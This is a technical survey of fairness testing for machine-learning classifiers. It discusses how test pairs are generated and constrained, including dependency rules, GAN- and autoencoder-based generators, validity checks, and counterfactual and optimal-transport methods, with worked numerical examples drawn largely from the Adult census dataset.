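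On either reading, the rate depends strongly on how the tester picks the records. Ma and colleagues tried a third method, which picks real records on which the model disagrees with a copy trained on altered protected attributes. For age on Adult, 78.0% of the records it picked were discriminatory. The rate for the same kind of network on the same data therefore ranged from 3.4% to 78.0%, and these figures are hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

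The choice of records also affects how successful a repair appears. Xiao and colleagues retrained their networks on discriminatory cases from their own tool, which uses a generative model to keep its records close to the real data. For race on the Adult dataset, the discriminatory share fell from 7.13% to 2.51% among random records, a drop of 65%, and from 16.31% to 8.63% among real records, a drop of 47%. A developer who checked only random records would therefore overestimate how much retraining had reduced discrimination among real people.

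## Can written rules screen out implausible test cases?

A tester who knows that no husband in a dataset should be female can write this down as a rule and have a program enforce it. Such a rule is called a *constraint*, and it can take several forms:

- A *range* limits one attribute. For example, a loan applicant's age must be between 18 and 90.
- A *logical rule* links attributes within one record. For example, nobody under 20 is married.
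- A *dependency rule* links the two records of a pair. For example, when sex changes from male to female, "Husband" becomes "Wife".

Ranges and logical rules only classify records as acceptable or unacceptable, while a dependency rule determines how to make the counterpart. A pair made with a dependency rule therefore no longer meets the flip-only definition.

### Discard, repair or build in

The simplest way to apply rules is to generate pairs as before and discard any pair in which either record breaks a rule. This works with every generator but can waste many draws. Only about 4.5% of uniformly random Adult records pass the earlier checks on education and marriage, so a tester would need about 22 draws for each usable base case.

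Repairing a bad record keeps the test case, but someone has to decide which entries to change. A record of a never-married woman with the entry "Husband" could be changed to describe a married man, a married woman or an unmarried woman, and the model may treat these three people differently.

The third option is to build the rules into the generator or solver so that it never produces records that break them. This saves computation but makes mistakes in the rules harder to notice, because there are no rejected records for a tester to count and read, as there would be with a filter.

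### One loan model, three ways of applying the rules

Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant as follows and approves anyone with at least 45 points:

score = age + 10 if male + 20 if the relationship entry is "husband".

In a small example, age can be 16, 18 or 40, and relationship can be husband, wife or unmarried. A flip-only test then has nine pairs to try.

| Age | Relationship | Man's score | Woman's score | Discriminatory pair? |
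|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Husband | 46 | 36 | Yes |
| 16 | Wife | 26 | 16 | No |
| 16 | Unmarried | 26 | 16 | No |
| 18 | Husband | 48 | 38 | Yes |
| 18 | Wife | 28 | 18 | No |
| 18 | Unmarried | 28 | 18 | No |
| 40 | Husband | 70 | 60 | No |
| 40 | Wife | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| 40 | Unmarried | 50 | 40 | Yes |

The tester now adopts four rules: applicants are at least 18, nobody under 20 is married, husbands are male and wives are female, and changing an applicant's sex also swaps "husband" and "wife".

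Discarding removes the three pairs aged 16. It also removes the four remaining pairs with a husband or wife, because each contains a female husband or a male wife. This leaves only the two unmarried pairs, one of which is discriminatory.

**Repairing** changes age 16 to 18, makes spouses under 20 unmarried, and corrects the relationship entry wherever it doesn't match the person's sex. Six of the nine pairs become the same pair of unmarried 18-year-olds, whom the model refuses. Two become a 40-year-old husband with 70 points and a 40-year-old wife with 40 points, and the last is the unmarried pair aged 40. Of these three distinct pairs, the two aged 40 are discriminatory.

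**Building the rules into the generator** produces those three pairs directly, if the generator uses the dependency rule to make the counterpart. A generator that holds the relationship entry fixed can produce only the two unmarried pairs.

| Method | Pairs tested | Discriminatory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Discard | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Repair, counting copies | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| Repair, without copies | 3 | 2 (67%) |
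| Build in, relationship held fixed | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Build in, with the dependency rule | 3 | 2 (67%) |

The model is the same in every row, yet discarding the pairs that broke a rule missed its largest bias, the 30-point gap between a husband and a wife of the same age. The same would happen with any model, because when a rule ties an attribute value to one sex, every flip-only pair with that value contains a record that breaks the rule and is discarded. In Adult, a filter that rejects female husbands and male wives would remove every husband and wife, about 45% of the people, from a flip-only test for sex discrimination.

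Discarding implausible test cases can only remove flags, but repairing them can also add flags. In the example, flipping only the sex of the 40-year-old husband revealed no discrimination, because the model approved both records. Changing the woman's entry from "husband" to "wife" made the pair discriminatory.

### What the published tools do

The neural network tool DICE applies what Monjezi and colleagues call common-sense constraints, such as a valid range for age. They suggest that users could add a rule that nobody below a certain age is married, but they don't specify the age.

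The DICE paper acknowledges that unrealistic counterparts can still cause false positives. Removing unrealistic versions of a person can't increase the number of score groups that DICE counts, so better rules would lower the severity it reports for a given record or leave it unchanged.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, which extends the same idea, uses rules of thumb, including one that a married woman cannot have the relationship entry "husband". It also describes how a solver can take such rules into account. The solver receives a statement of this form, in which F₁ and F₂ are copies of the same network:

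(precondition and domain constraints and y = F₁(x) and y′ = F₂(x′)) → postcondition.

The precondition requires x and x′ to match in their unprotected attributes, and the postcondition requires their outputs, y and y′, to be equal. The solver searches for a pair that satisfies the precondition and the domain constraints but produces different outputs. If the constraints exclude female husbands, the solver cannot return a pair that includes one.

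Huang and colleagues build such constraints into their solver-based tool, PyFair. Numerical attributes get upper and lower limits, and integers and categories get a fixed list of values. Many networks represent a category as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each possible value, so PyFair also needs a rule that exactly one position is 1. Without this rule, a solver could return someone who is both a husband and a wife, or who belongs to no category at all. Huang and colleagues warn that the validity of the pairs PyFair finds depends on such constraints.

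Each listed constraint concerns a single attribute, however, so a female husband satisfies all of them. This matters more for PyFair than for a tool that counts discriminatory cases, because PyFair reports a model as unfair as soon as it finds one discriminatory pair, even if the pair includes an impossible person. PyFair found a discriminatory pair in 15 of the 17 networks that Huang and colleagues tested on several protected attributes at once, including all 12 trained on Adult.

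Adding a rule about husbands would create the opposite problem. PyFair requires both records to be valid and to match in every unprotected attribute, so it could no longer compare a husband with anyone of the other sex. A proof that no discriminatory pair exists would then not cover sex discrimination against married people. In general, stricter rules make it easier to prove a model fair because the proof covers fewer people.

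*Fairness Invariants* uses dependency rules to avoid implausible test cases. Its tool, Remi, flips the protected attribute and then updates the attributes that depend on it. The paper tests Remi on six small decision programs whose code is known, and takes the dependency rules from their logic. For neural networks, a change of sex also updates the relationship entry, but the paper acknowledges that other dependencies may be unknown, so some altered cases may be invalid. One of its methods for explaining where a model discriminates learns only from the original cases, partly to avoid invalid combinations of attributes in the altered ones.

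### Has anyone measured whether the rules help?

None of these four papers compares the same tool on the same model with and without its realism rules, so we don't know how many false positives the rules remove, or how many real cases they remove by mistake.

*Fairness Invariants* comes closest to answering this. In three hiring programs, each with 30,000 simulated applicants, the tool Remi found 2,250, 968 and 582 discriminatory pairs. AFT, an earlier search tool that uses the flip-only definition, found none. The tools also search differently, so the dependency rules may not explain the whole gap. But the rules must explain all 2,250 pairs in the first program, because its decision code never reads ethnicity and flipping ethnicity alone therefore cannot change the decision.

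A controlled comparison would take little work. A tester could run one generator twice on the same model, with and without the rules, and check a random sample of the pairs that differ. Yu and colleagues have done the manual part for 100 cases, but they corrected each one by judgement, so their error rates do not measure how well a fixed set of rules would do.

### Rules can delete real people

The main objection to written rules is that many describe convention, and the people who break conventions are often those a fairness test should protect. In the loan example, the rule that nobody under 20 is married removed an 18-year-old husband with 48 points and an 18-year-old wife with 18 points. Some 18-year-olds are married, and the model approves the husband and refuses the wife. Without that rule, repairing would give four distinct pairs, three of them discriminatory.

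Some combinations of values are impossible only because of how a dataset codes its answers, while others would be impossible for any person. Many rules that testers might write exclude combinations that aren't impossible in either sense.

| Rule | Basis | Real people it could delete |
|---|---|---|
| In Adult, the education number matches the education label | Coding | None |
| In Adult, a "Husband" is male | Coding | Very few, if the four exceptions in the data are not errors |
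| A loan applicant is at least 18 | The lender's policy | None who could get the loan |
| Two spouses on a joint application have different sexes | Convention | Same-sex couples |
| A parent is at least 18 years older than their child | Convention | Teenage parents and some step-parents |
| A mechanic is male | Pattern in the data | Female mechanics |

The second and fourth rules look alike but have different effects. Adult records one person at a time, so the rule about husbands doesn't exclude a woman married to another woman, who could have the entry "Wife". On a joint application that lists both partners, a rule requiring different sexes would exclude every same-sex married couple. Old data can make this rule look safe. The Adult data, for example, come from 1994, ten years before Massachusetts became the first American state to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples.

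A rule learned from data can turn a common pattern into a requirement. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022) generate small test sets in which every pair of values from any two attributes appears at least once. Without constraints, this method always produces contradictions in a dataset like Adult, because some test has to combine "female" with "Husband". They therefore run the Apriori algorithm, which finds values that often occur together in the training data, and use its top ten rules as constraints.

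Patel and colleagues give the example of a model for admissions decisions. Apriori finds that applicants from California have a final score of at least 70, so the tests, which they call valid, include no Californian with a lower score. But a Californian could score 65, and if the model discriminated only among Californians scoring below 70, these tests would miss it. On the Adult dataset, 676 tests found between 11 and 58 discriminatory cases, depending on the type of model. Patel and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the constraints.

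Learned rules are especially harmful when they involve the protected attribute. Suppose a dataset has 200 mechanics, four of them women. The rule that mechanics are male holds for 98% of them, but it rejects the four women and the female counterpart of each of the 196 men. A flip-only test that discards pairs containing a rejected case therefore can't detect any sex discrimination among mechanics.

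One reply to the objection is to use strict rules only to enforce the dataset's coding and the limits on who can use the system. Such rules can exclude a 10-year-old loan applicant, or a record whose education number doesn't match its education level, without any loss. This answers most of the objection, but it leaves many odd records in the test, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

Testers can also label unusual records instead of deleting them, and report results with and without them. If the model discriminates in both sets of results, the finding holds whether or not such people exist. If it discriminates only when the unusual records are included, the report should say so, and someone who understands the system's users can review those records.

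A third precaution is to run each proposed rule on real records first and read the records it rejects. In Adult, the rule about husbands and wives rejects only the four exceptions. A rule that passes this check may still be wrong, since a rare group may be missing from the data.

Repairing also avoids some deletions, because a wife stays in the test with a husband as her counterpart. But dependency rules also contain conventions. If a man applies for a loan jointly with his husband and the tester changes only his sex, the counterpart is half of an opposite-sex couple. If the tester changes the sex of both partners, they remain a same-sex couple. Both counterparts are plausible, so a rule about validity doesn't determine which one to use.

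### What students accepted as a counterpart

Yu and colleagues studied how people make such choices in a class survey of 17 undergraduate and graduate students. Each student started with a man's record that had a favourable prediction and changed his sex to female. The students then tried to make the prediction unfavourable by changing up to seven features of the record.

Nine students succeeded, making between two and seven changes. Other students then wrote 12 reviews of the results. In all 12, the reviewer accepted the counterpart as valid, meaning that it respected real-world constraints, but in six the reviewer judged it too far from the original record. One student, for example, had changed the person's level of education.

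The survey was small, and the task encouraged students to keep editing until the decision changed, much as a search tool does. Still, it shows a limit that better rules would not remove. Ranges and logical rules check each record separately, so they would pass a pair such as a 50-year-old male surgeon and a 22-year-old female cashier. Both are plausible loan applicants, but different decisions for them are poor evidence of sex discrimination.

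The students also disagreed about which attributes may change. Some thought a different country of origin made the counterpart too different from the original. Most tried changing race to Black as well, because they believed this could strongly affect the prediction while keeping the counterpart valid and close to the original. But if a pair differs in both sex and race, a changed decision does not show which attribute mattered, even if both records are realistic.

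## Can models trained on real data generate plausible test cases?

A generative model learns from real records which values tend to occur together, so nobody has to write that knowledge as rules. Xiao and colleagues built Latent Imitator around such a model and presented the tool as the first to generate "natural" discriminatory cases, meaning cases that are in-distribution, or statistically similar to real data.

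Latent Imitator uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record. The discriminator learns to tell generated records from real ones, while the generator learns to produce records that the discriminator classifies as real.

### How Latent Imitator works

Latent Imitator searches a generator's latent vectors for the tested model's decision boundary, near which flipping a protected attribute is most likely to change the decision. The generator therefore produces every base case that the method finds.

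1. Train the GAN on the dataset. This took 13 minutes on average for the four tables in the study.
2. Draw a million random latent vectors, turn each into a record, and run the tested model on it.
3. Keep the vectors on which the model was confident, with a score above 0.7, and balance the two decisions at 50,000 examples each.
4. Fit a straight boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the vectors with favourable decisions from the rest.
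5. Move each of the million vectors onto the boundary by the shortest route.
6. Add two neighbours, one on either side of the boundary.
7. Turn the three vectors into records and flip the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first record whose decision changes.

For the move in step 5, divide w and b by the length of w, and call the results u and c. A vector z then moves to

z₀ = z − (u·z + c)u,

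and its two neighbours are

z₊ = z₀ + λu and z₋ = z₀ − λu.

The tester chooses λ, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.3. Suppose the latent vectors have two numbers and the fitted boundary has w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The length of w is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = −1. The vector z = (2, 1) is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1 unit from the boundary, and it moves to (1.4, 0.2). With λ = 0.3, the neighbours of that new point are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04).

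The neighbours matter because a neural network's real boundary is rarely straight. On the Adult dataset, the vectors on the fitted boundary alone gave an average of 56,637 discriminatory cases per protected attribute, and adding the neighbours raised this to about 122,000. With a random boundary instead of the fitted one, the average was 8,418.

The table compares seven tools on neural networks, with a limit of one hour per run. Each figure is an average over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

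| Tool | Uses gradients? | Discriminatory cases found | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Imitator | No | 149,711 | 81% |
| NeuronFair | Yes | 8,301 | 69% |
| EIDIG | Yes | 8,222 | 69% |
| ADF | Yes | 7,987 | 69% |
| Aequitas | No | 2,451 | 58% |
| ExpGA | No | 49,981 | 55% |
| SG | No | 8,121 | 49% |

Latent Imitator had naturalness scores of 80% to 83% on every combination. Its lead in the number of cases found was smaller on random forests, where it averaged about 10,800 and SG about 4,900. It gets at most one case from each starting vector, so its totals don't come from the neighbours of a few seeds, as ADF's do.

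### What the naturalness score measures

The score compares the whole set of discriminatory records with the whole dataset. It is the average of two averages:

naturalness = ½ × (average column score + average pair score).

For a categorical column, such as sex, the column score is 1 minus half the sum of the differences between each category's share in the real and generated data. If 67% of real people and 57% of generated people are men, the shares of men and women each differ by ten percentage points, so the score is 90%. For a numerical column, the score is 1 minus the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions. The pair score does the same for combinations of two columns, or compares the correlations if both columns are numerical.

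A high score is compatible with a very large number of impossible people. Adult has 13 attributes in this study, which makes 13 columns and 78 pairs of columns. Suppose someone takes the real data and reverses the sex of every husband and wife. About 45% of the records now contradict themselves, but 12 of the columns and 66 of the pairs are exactly as before, and each of these scores 100%. Even if everything that involves sex scored zero, the total would be

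½ × (12/13 + 66/78) = 88%.

That is higher than Latent Imitator's score on any dataset. A low score is still useful: ExpGA's 41% for sex on Adult shows that its cases, as a group, are far from the census data. But no score of this kind can show that a single record is realistic, and a finding of discrimination often depends on single records.

The benchmark would also be slightly better if it included only the real discriminatory records, those of people for whom flipping race changed the decision. They made up 16% of the real people in Adult and may not resemble the other 84%, so even a perfectly realistic sample of them could score well below 100%.

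### Are natural cases better for repairing a model?

Xiao and colleagues retrained each network on its original data plus generated cases equal to 30% of the dataset's size. They used the same number of cases from each tool, so Latent Imitator did not benefit from supplying more. The table shows the share of real records for which flipping the protected attribute still changed the decision.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Before retraining | Best result with ADF, NeuronFair, SG or ExpGA | With Latent Imitator |
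|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 16.3% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Adult, age | 26.9% | 24.7% | 17.3% |
| Bank, age | 27.9% | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Credit, gender | 15.5% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| Credit, age | 42.2% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| Meps, gender | 11.7% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

This is the best evidence that realistic base cases have practical value, although the benefit was large only on Adult and Bank. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 88.2% to 87.0% for race on Adult.

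The improvement is mostly in how often flipping the attribute changes a prediction. For race on Adult, the share of real records whose prediction changed fell by almost half, but the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions fell only from 0.09 to 0.08. A second group measure, which compares error rates, fell from 0.04 to 0.02. The first gap probably changed little because training on flipped pairs makes a network ignore the entry for race but still allows it to use proxies.

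### The counterpart is still a flip

On tabular data, Latent Imitator generates only the base case. It then changes just the protected attribute to make the counterpart, so a realistic record of a husband can become a record of a female husband. A better generator does not help, because flipping sex makes about 45% of the real records in Adult self-contradictory.

Flipping a protected attribute in Adult could still produce unrealistic test cases, even though Xiao and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.09 between attributes. If seven of the 78 pairs of attributes were perfectly correlated and the other 71 were unrelated, the average would still be 0.09.

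*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) used mutual information, which suits categories better. It measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The mutual information between relationship and sex in Adult is 0.27. The total uncertainty about sex is about 0.63 on the same scale, so knowing relationship alone removes more than 40% of it.

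Xiao and colleagues did generate the counterpart when they tested images, because a photograph has no entry for gender to flip. They fitted a second boundary in the latent space, this time between male and female faces, and moved each vector to its mirror image on the other side:

z′ = z − 2(u·z + c)u,

where u and c now describe the gender boundary. In an hour, the tool found about 5,000 discriminatory cases among 50,000 tests of a network that detects smiles. The network was more likely to see a smile on the female version of a face.

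Crossing the boundary changes whatever goes with gender in the training photographs, which is both a strength and a weakness. If the women in those photographs smile more often than the men, it may also add a smile, and a change in the network's answer would then be correct.

Most later tools for tabular data still flip the protected attribute. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gradients that tools like ADF need. It raises one input by a small amount h, observes the change in the model's output, and divides that change by h, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported a nearly 15-fold gain in effectiveness over Aequitas. The counterpart must still match the base case in every unprotected attribute.

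### What CausalFT adds

CausalFT comes closer to addressing the problem because it looks for the attribute most closely tied to the protected one. Du and Chen use LiNGAM to infer a causal graph from the data, assuming that effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. They then estimate the strength of each direct link from the protected attribute. On the Adult dataset, the method pairs sex with relationship, race with native country and age with marital status.

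The search may then pair a husband with a wife, a comparison missing from flip-only tests. But the records in a final pair may differ only in sex, so Du and Chen class this pair as invalid. CausalFT tries to repair it by searching the test data for a record that differs from one of the two only in sex. For the husband, that would be a woman recorded as a husband, and the data contain almost none, so the tool has to discard most husband-and-wife pairs.

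CausalFT produced an average of 4,314 pairs across generators and runs on one Adult network, with sex as the protected attribute. Of these, 649 were invalid in Du and Chen's sense, and the tool repaired 476. These figures measure compliance with the flip-only definition, not whether the people could exist. CausalFT's checks on ranges and real matches still let impossible counterparts through. CausalFT does make the search more effective, and its choice of attribute could also help a tester decide which entry to examine first for contradictions.

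### Generating the counterpart as well

A generator can also learn to produce comparable people directly. Li, Xia and Liu (2023), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, call two records comparable if they meet three conditions:

- they differ in at most a set number of categories;
- no numerical attribute differs by more than a set amount;
- they have the same true outcome.

Li and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on pairs of real records that meet the definition of comparable people, whose protected attributes may differ freely. The generator receives a record, a new value for the protected attribute and random noise, and produces a record for a comparable person. The discriminator receives both records and the difference between them, so it can learn which differences are typical of real pairs.

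The generator's output may not meet the definition, so Li and colleagues use the same definition to filter it. The filter limits how much the unprotected attributes may change but does not require any of them to change. A record of a husband whose sex is simply switched to female therefore passes, and only the generator's training makes such a record less likely. Li and colleagues used their records to train fairer models, where a few bad examples do less harm than they would as evidence in a test.

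TabChange, from June 2026, is a more direct successor to Latent Imitator. It first calculates the mutual information between the protected attribute and every other attribute. If none of the values exceeds 0.1, it simply flips the attribute. Otherwise it trains three networks:

- an encoder, which compresses a record into a short code;
- a discriminator, which learns to guess the protected attribute from the code;
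- a decoder, which rebuilds the record from the code and a stated value of the protected attribute.

The encoder learns to make the discriminator fail, so the code should contain little information about sex. To make a counterpart, the tool encodes a man's record and decodes it as a woman's. The decoder then has to produce entries that fit a woman, such as "Wife".

Dahal and Kacker compared this generator with a conditional autoencoder, whose encoding of a record still contains information about the original sex, and a diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes it. They called a counterpart natural if it obeyed rules mined from the dataset. The last two columns give the average distance between a counterpart and its original record.

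| Dataset and attribute | Natural, TabChange | Natural, autoencoder | Distance, TabChange | Distance, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 99.8% | 100% | 2.75 | 3.47 |
| American public health coverage, sex | 99.1% | 99.9% | 4.52 | 2.34 |
| Credit, sex | 45% | 85% | 2.00 | 7.47 |

On Adult, the diffusion model reached only 82.8%, with a distance of 3.87. TabChange is therefore the best of the three, but its average distance of 2.75 is still larger than it should be. Such datasets store each category as a row of zeros and ones, so changing one category alters two positions and gives a distance of √2, or 1.41. Changing both sex and relationship gives a distance of 2, so an average of 2.75 means that other entries are changing too. If the tested model's decision also changes, the cause might be a new occupation rather than the change of sex.

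In the Credit dataset, no other attribute has a mutual information above 0.04 with sex, so TabChange flipped the sex attribute, yet 55% of the counterparts broke a mined rule. Several attributes that are each weakly linked to sex may together be strongly linked to it, which checking one pair at a time would miss. Alternatively, some of the rules may be coincidences, since the dataset has only 1,000 records and 20 attributes. The autoencoder's counterparts broke fewer rules, but only because they were very different from the original applicants.

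Dahal and Kacker evaluated the counterparts themselves but did not measure how they affect whether a model is judged discriminatory. A natural next experiment would be to apply TabChange to the 100 cases that Yu and colleagues corrected by hand.

### Can a learned check reject implausible records?

A tester could keep an existing generator and train a second model to reject its bad output. The evidence on such checks comes from images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle, on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Both use an autoencoder that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the checks mark an image as invalid when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

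Five tools generated the images, and 220 people judged whether they could recognise what each one showed. Two people looked at each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded any image on which the two people disagreed. The checks matched the human verdict 78% of the time on average.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the images were valid. People accepted 819 of the 914 images on which they agreed, so a check that accepted every image would have been right about 90% of the time. SelfOracle, the better of the two checks, rejected 29 of the 95 invalid images, all of them house numbers from one tool. It rejected 75 of that tool's 76 house-number images, including 46 that people could read.

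Both kinds of error have parallels in tabular data. The wrongly rejected house numbers were legible but black and white, unlike the coloured photographs in the training data. A very young graduate is also unusual but possible. Some of the wrongly accepted pictures combined familiar details incoherently, much as a record of a female husband in the Adult dataset combines two common values. An autoencoder might reconstruct this record with an error in only one of 13 attributes, and rate it as more plausible than the record of a real person with several rare values.

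Riccio and Tonella also found that a valid generated image may no longer show what the original did. People accepted 90% of the house-number images from one generator, Sinvad, as valid, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed the original digit. The equivalent problem in a fairness test is a counterpart who is a plausible woman but is not comparable to the original man.

Adding human judgement improves the results. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini et al., 2025) describes a tool that compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures. A classifier uses these measures to predict whether the alteration is acceptable. When its confidence is too low, a person decides, and the classifier is retrained on the answer. The method reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9 percentage points above earlier methods given the same amount of manual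 work.

The measures apply only to images, but the procedure would suit a table well because it judges pairs of records rather than single ones. Useful measures for a table might include the number of entries that differ, the distance to the nearest real person, and how often each entry occurs with the new value of the protected attribute. The last measure would flag "Husband" with "female". A person would then review doubtful cases, such as the young graduate, instead of letting an automatic filter discard them. The labels would still reflect the reviewers' ideas about who can exist, and Yu and colleagues' students disagreed about that.

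### How generators lose rare groups

Generators are often least accurate for the people a fairness test is meant to protect. A GAN is trained on small batches of records, and Xiao and colleagues used batches of 500. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data is absent from about 61% of such batches (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The discriminator is therefore trained on few examples of the group, and leaving the group out barely increases the generator's loss. In the extreme case, known as mode collapse, a generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. Xiao and colleagues mention mode collapse as a reason their method would be hard to extend to text.

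Naturalness scores barely change when a generator omits a small group. If a generator never produces a racial group that makes up 1% of Adult, and everything else stays about the same, the scores for the race column and for the 12 column pairs that include race each fall by one point. The overall score falls by only about a tenth of a point. If the tested model discriminates mainly against that group, the test would miss the discrimination while appearing highly realistic.

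Some designs reduce the problem. CTGAN, the model inside Latent Imitator, includes a method for handling columns with rare categories, and TabChange gives rare values of the protected attribute more weight in its discriminator. These measures work on one attribute at a time, so a rare combination of common values can still disappear. A tester can check for losses by comparing how many people the real and generated data contain in each group and each combination of groups. If a group has shrunk or vanished, the tester can add its real members to the test.

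Generators are most attractive when the real data include few members of a group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) cites work in which synthetic data made detailed evaluation possible when tests on limited real data were unreliable. But a generator learns about a small group from the same few records. If it turns 20 real people into 10,000 generated ones, the margin of error calculated from the 10,000 will be misleadingly small, because all the information about the group still comes from 20 people.

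## What else should change when the protected attribute changes?

A test that flips only gender compares a woman's loan application with an otherwise identical one from a man. But if women in her society earn less than equally able men, she would probably have had a higher salary as a man. The tester has to decide whether the man's application should list her actual salary or the higher one.

Alvarez and Ruggieri call keeping her salary *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") and raising it *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed"). The first tests whether the model responds to the entry for sex, and the second tests whether sex affects the decision by any route, including through proxies.

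To detect proxy bias, a tester needs a way to fill in the rest of the counterpart's record, though some critics doubt that "the same person, but a man" makes sense at all. A written rule can change "Husband" to "Wife", but it can't supply a salary. Testers can get one by using a causal model, matching the two groups, or combining a causal model with a search for similar people.

### Recomputing the record from a causal model

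Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a model counterfactually fair if it would make the same decision about a person in a world where that person belonged to another group. Their method needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each attribute depends on other attributes and on background variables. The background variables stand for everything about the person that the protected attribute doesn't affect. The method builds the counterpart in three steps:

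1. Abduction: infer the person's background variables from the actual record.
2. Action: change the protected attribute.
3. Prediction: keep the background variables and recompute every attribute that the protected attribute affects.

The formal condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute A. X is the rest of the record, U the background variables and Ŷ the model's decision. The subscript A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recomputing its effects. Both sides start from the same actual record, so the condition compares two versions of one person.

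A bank that Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated makes the steps easy to follow, because they wrote its equations themselves. With the random penalties in the simulation replaced by their averages, the equations are:

salary = U₁ − 15,000 × female

balance = U₂ + 0.3 × salary − 1,200 × female

The bank never sees an applicant's sex. It approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds 225,000.

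A woman with a salary of $88,000 and a balance of $25,400 has a score of 215,000, so the bank refuses her. Changing only "female" from 1 to 0 doesn't change the decision. A more realistic test also recomputes her salary and balance. Abduction gives U₁ = 88,000 + 15,000 = 103,000 and U₂ = 25,400 − 26,400 + 1,200 = 200. With "female" set to 0, these values give a man with a salary of $103,000 and a balance of 30,900 + 200 = $31,100. His score is 258,500, so the bank approves him.

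Changing the other attributes doesn't always change the decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a woman who earns $35,000 and has $7,048 in her account. In their causal model, her male counterpart earns $50,796 and has $13,852. Under the bank's rule, she scores 70,240 and he scores 120,056, so the bank would refuse both.

### The law school model

Real data come without equations, so someone has to propose them. Kusner and colleagues used the same law school survey that Alvarez and Ruggieri later turned into an admissions test. It records students' race, sex, undergraduate grades, admission test scores and first-year grades in law school. Kusner and colleagues assumed that a hidden variable, which they called knowledge, affects all three academic results. Race and sex also affect the results in this model, but they don't affect knowledge. The equation for undergraduate grades is

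grades = b + w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + random error,

where the data determine b and the weights. The other two results have similar equations with their own weights.

To find the white counterpart of a Black student, the method estimates the student's knowledge from their actual record, changes race, and generates new grades and a new test score. The same record could come from students with different levels of knowledge, so the method produces a range of counterparts.

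Kusner and colleagues then checked two models that predict first-year grades. One used every attribute, and its predictions shifted when they changed students' race in this way. The other did not use race or sex, so it would pass any flip-only test, but its predictions also shifted by a smaller amount. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions, because sex has only a weak effect on grades and test scores in the fitted equations.

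A model that predicts from estimated knowledge alone is counterfactually fair if the causal model is right. It was slightly less accurate than the model that used all the inputs, with a typical error of 0.929 compared with 0.873 on the scale of first-year grades.

### How the two tests can give opposite verdicts

Kusner and colleagues also describe a car insurer that can't observe aggressive driving. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents than other people.

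Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the group, and their expected accident cost equals their aggression. Model A sets the price at the preference for red, minus 2 for members of the group. Model B does not use race and sets the price at the preference for red. The base case is a member of the group with an aggression of 3.

| Driver | In the group? | Preference for red | Model A's price | Model B's price |
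|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Flip-only counterpart | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal counterpart | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Flipping race alone flags model A and passes model B, while the causal test passes A and flags B. Model A still treats drivers differently by race in the most literal sense, but it uses race only to cancel the effect of race on car colour, so it charges each driver the right price. Model B overcharges everyone in the group.

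### Matching one group to the other

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, designed a method that needs no causal model. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. With equal numbers of women and men, an optimal transport map f pairs each woman with a different man so as to minimise

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Here n is the number of women, xᵢ is the record of woman i, and c measures how different two records are. Black and colleagues add up the differences between the two records' attributes and square the total.

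In a small example, three women have 2, 5 and 8 years of experience, and three men have 4, 7 and 10. An employer's model selects anyone with at least 6 years and does not use sex as an input. Pairing the women with the men as 2 with 4, 5 with 7 and 8 with 10 gives the smallest total squared difference in experience, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The next smallest total is 30.

| Woman's experience | Decision | Matched man's experience | Decision |
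|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Rejected | 4 years | Rejected |
| 5 years | Rejected | 7 years | Hired |
| 8 years | Hired | 10 years | Hired |

The woman with 5 years is the only one whose counterpart gets a different decision. Black and colleagues call the set of such people the *flipset*. The *negative flipset* contains women the model rejects even though it hires their counterparts, and the *positive flipset* contains women it hires even though it rejects their counterparts. In this example, the negative flipset has one member and the positive flipset is empty, whereas a test that flips only the protected attribute would find no changed decisions.

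FlipTest also produces a *transparency report*, which ranks attributes by how much the people in a flipset differ from their counterparts. One ranking uses the average difference, and another uses the average sign of the difference, which shows how consistent its direction is. Here the average difference in experience is −2 years and the average sign is −1, so everyone in the negative flipset has less experience than her match. The report shows which attributes are associated with the changed decisions, but it can't show that the model used them.

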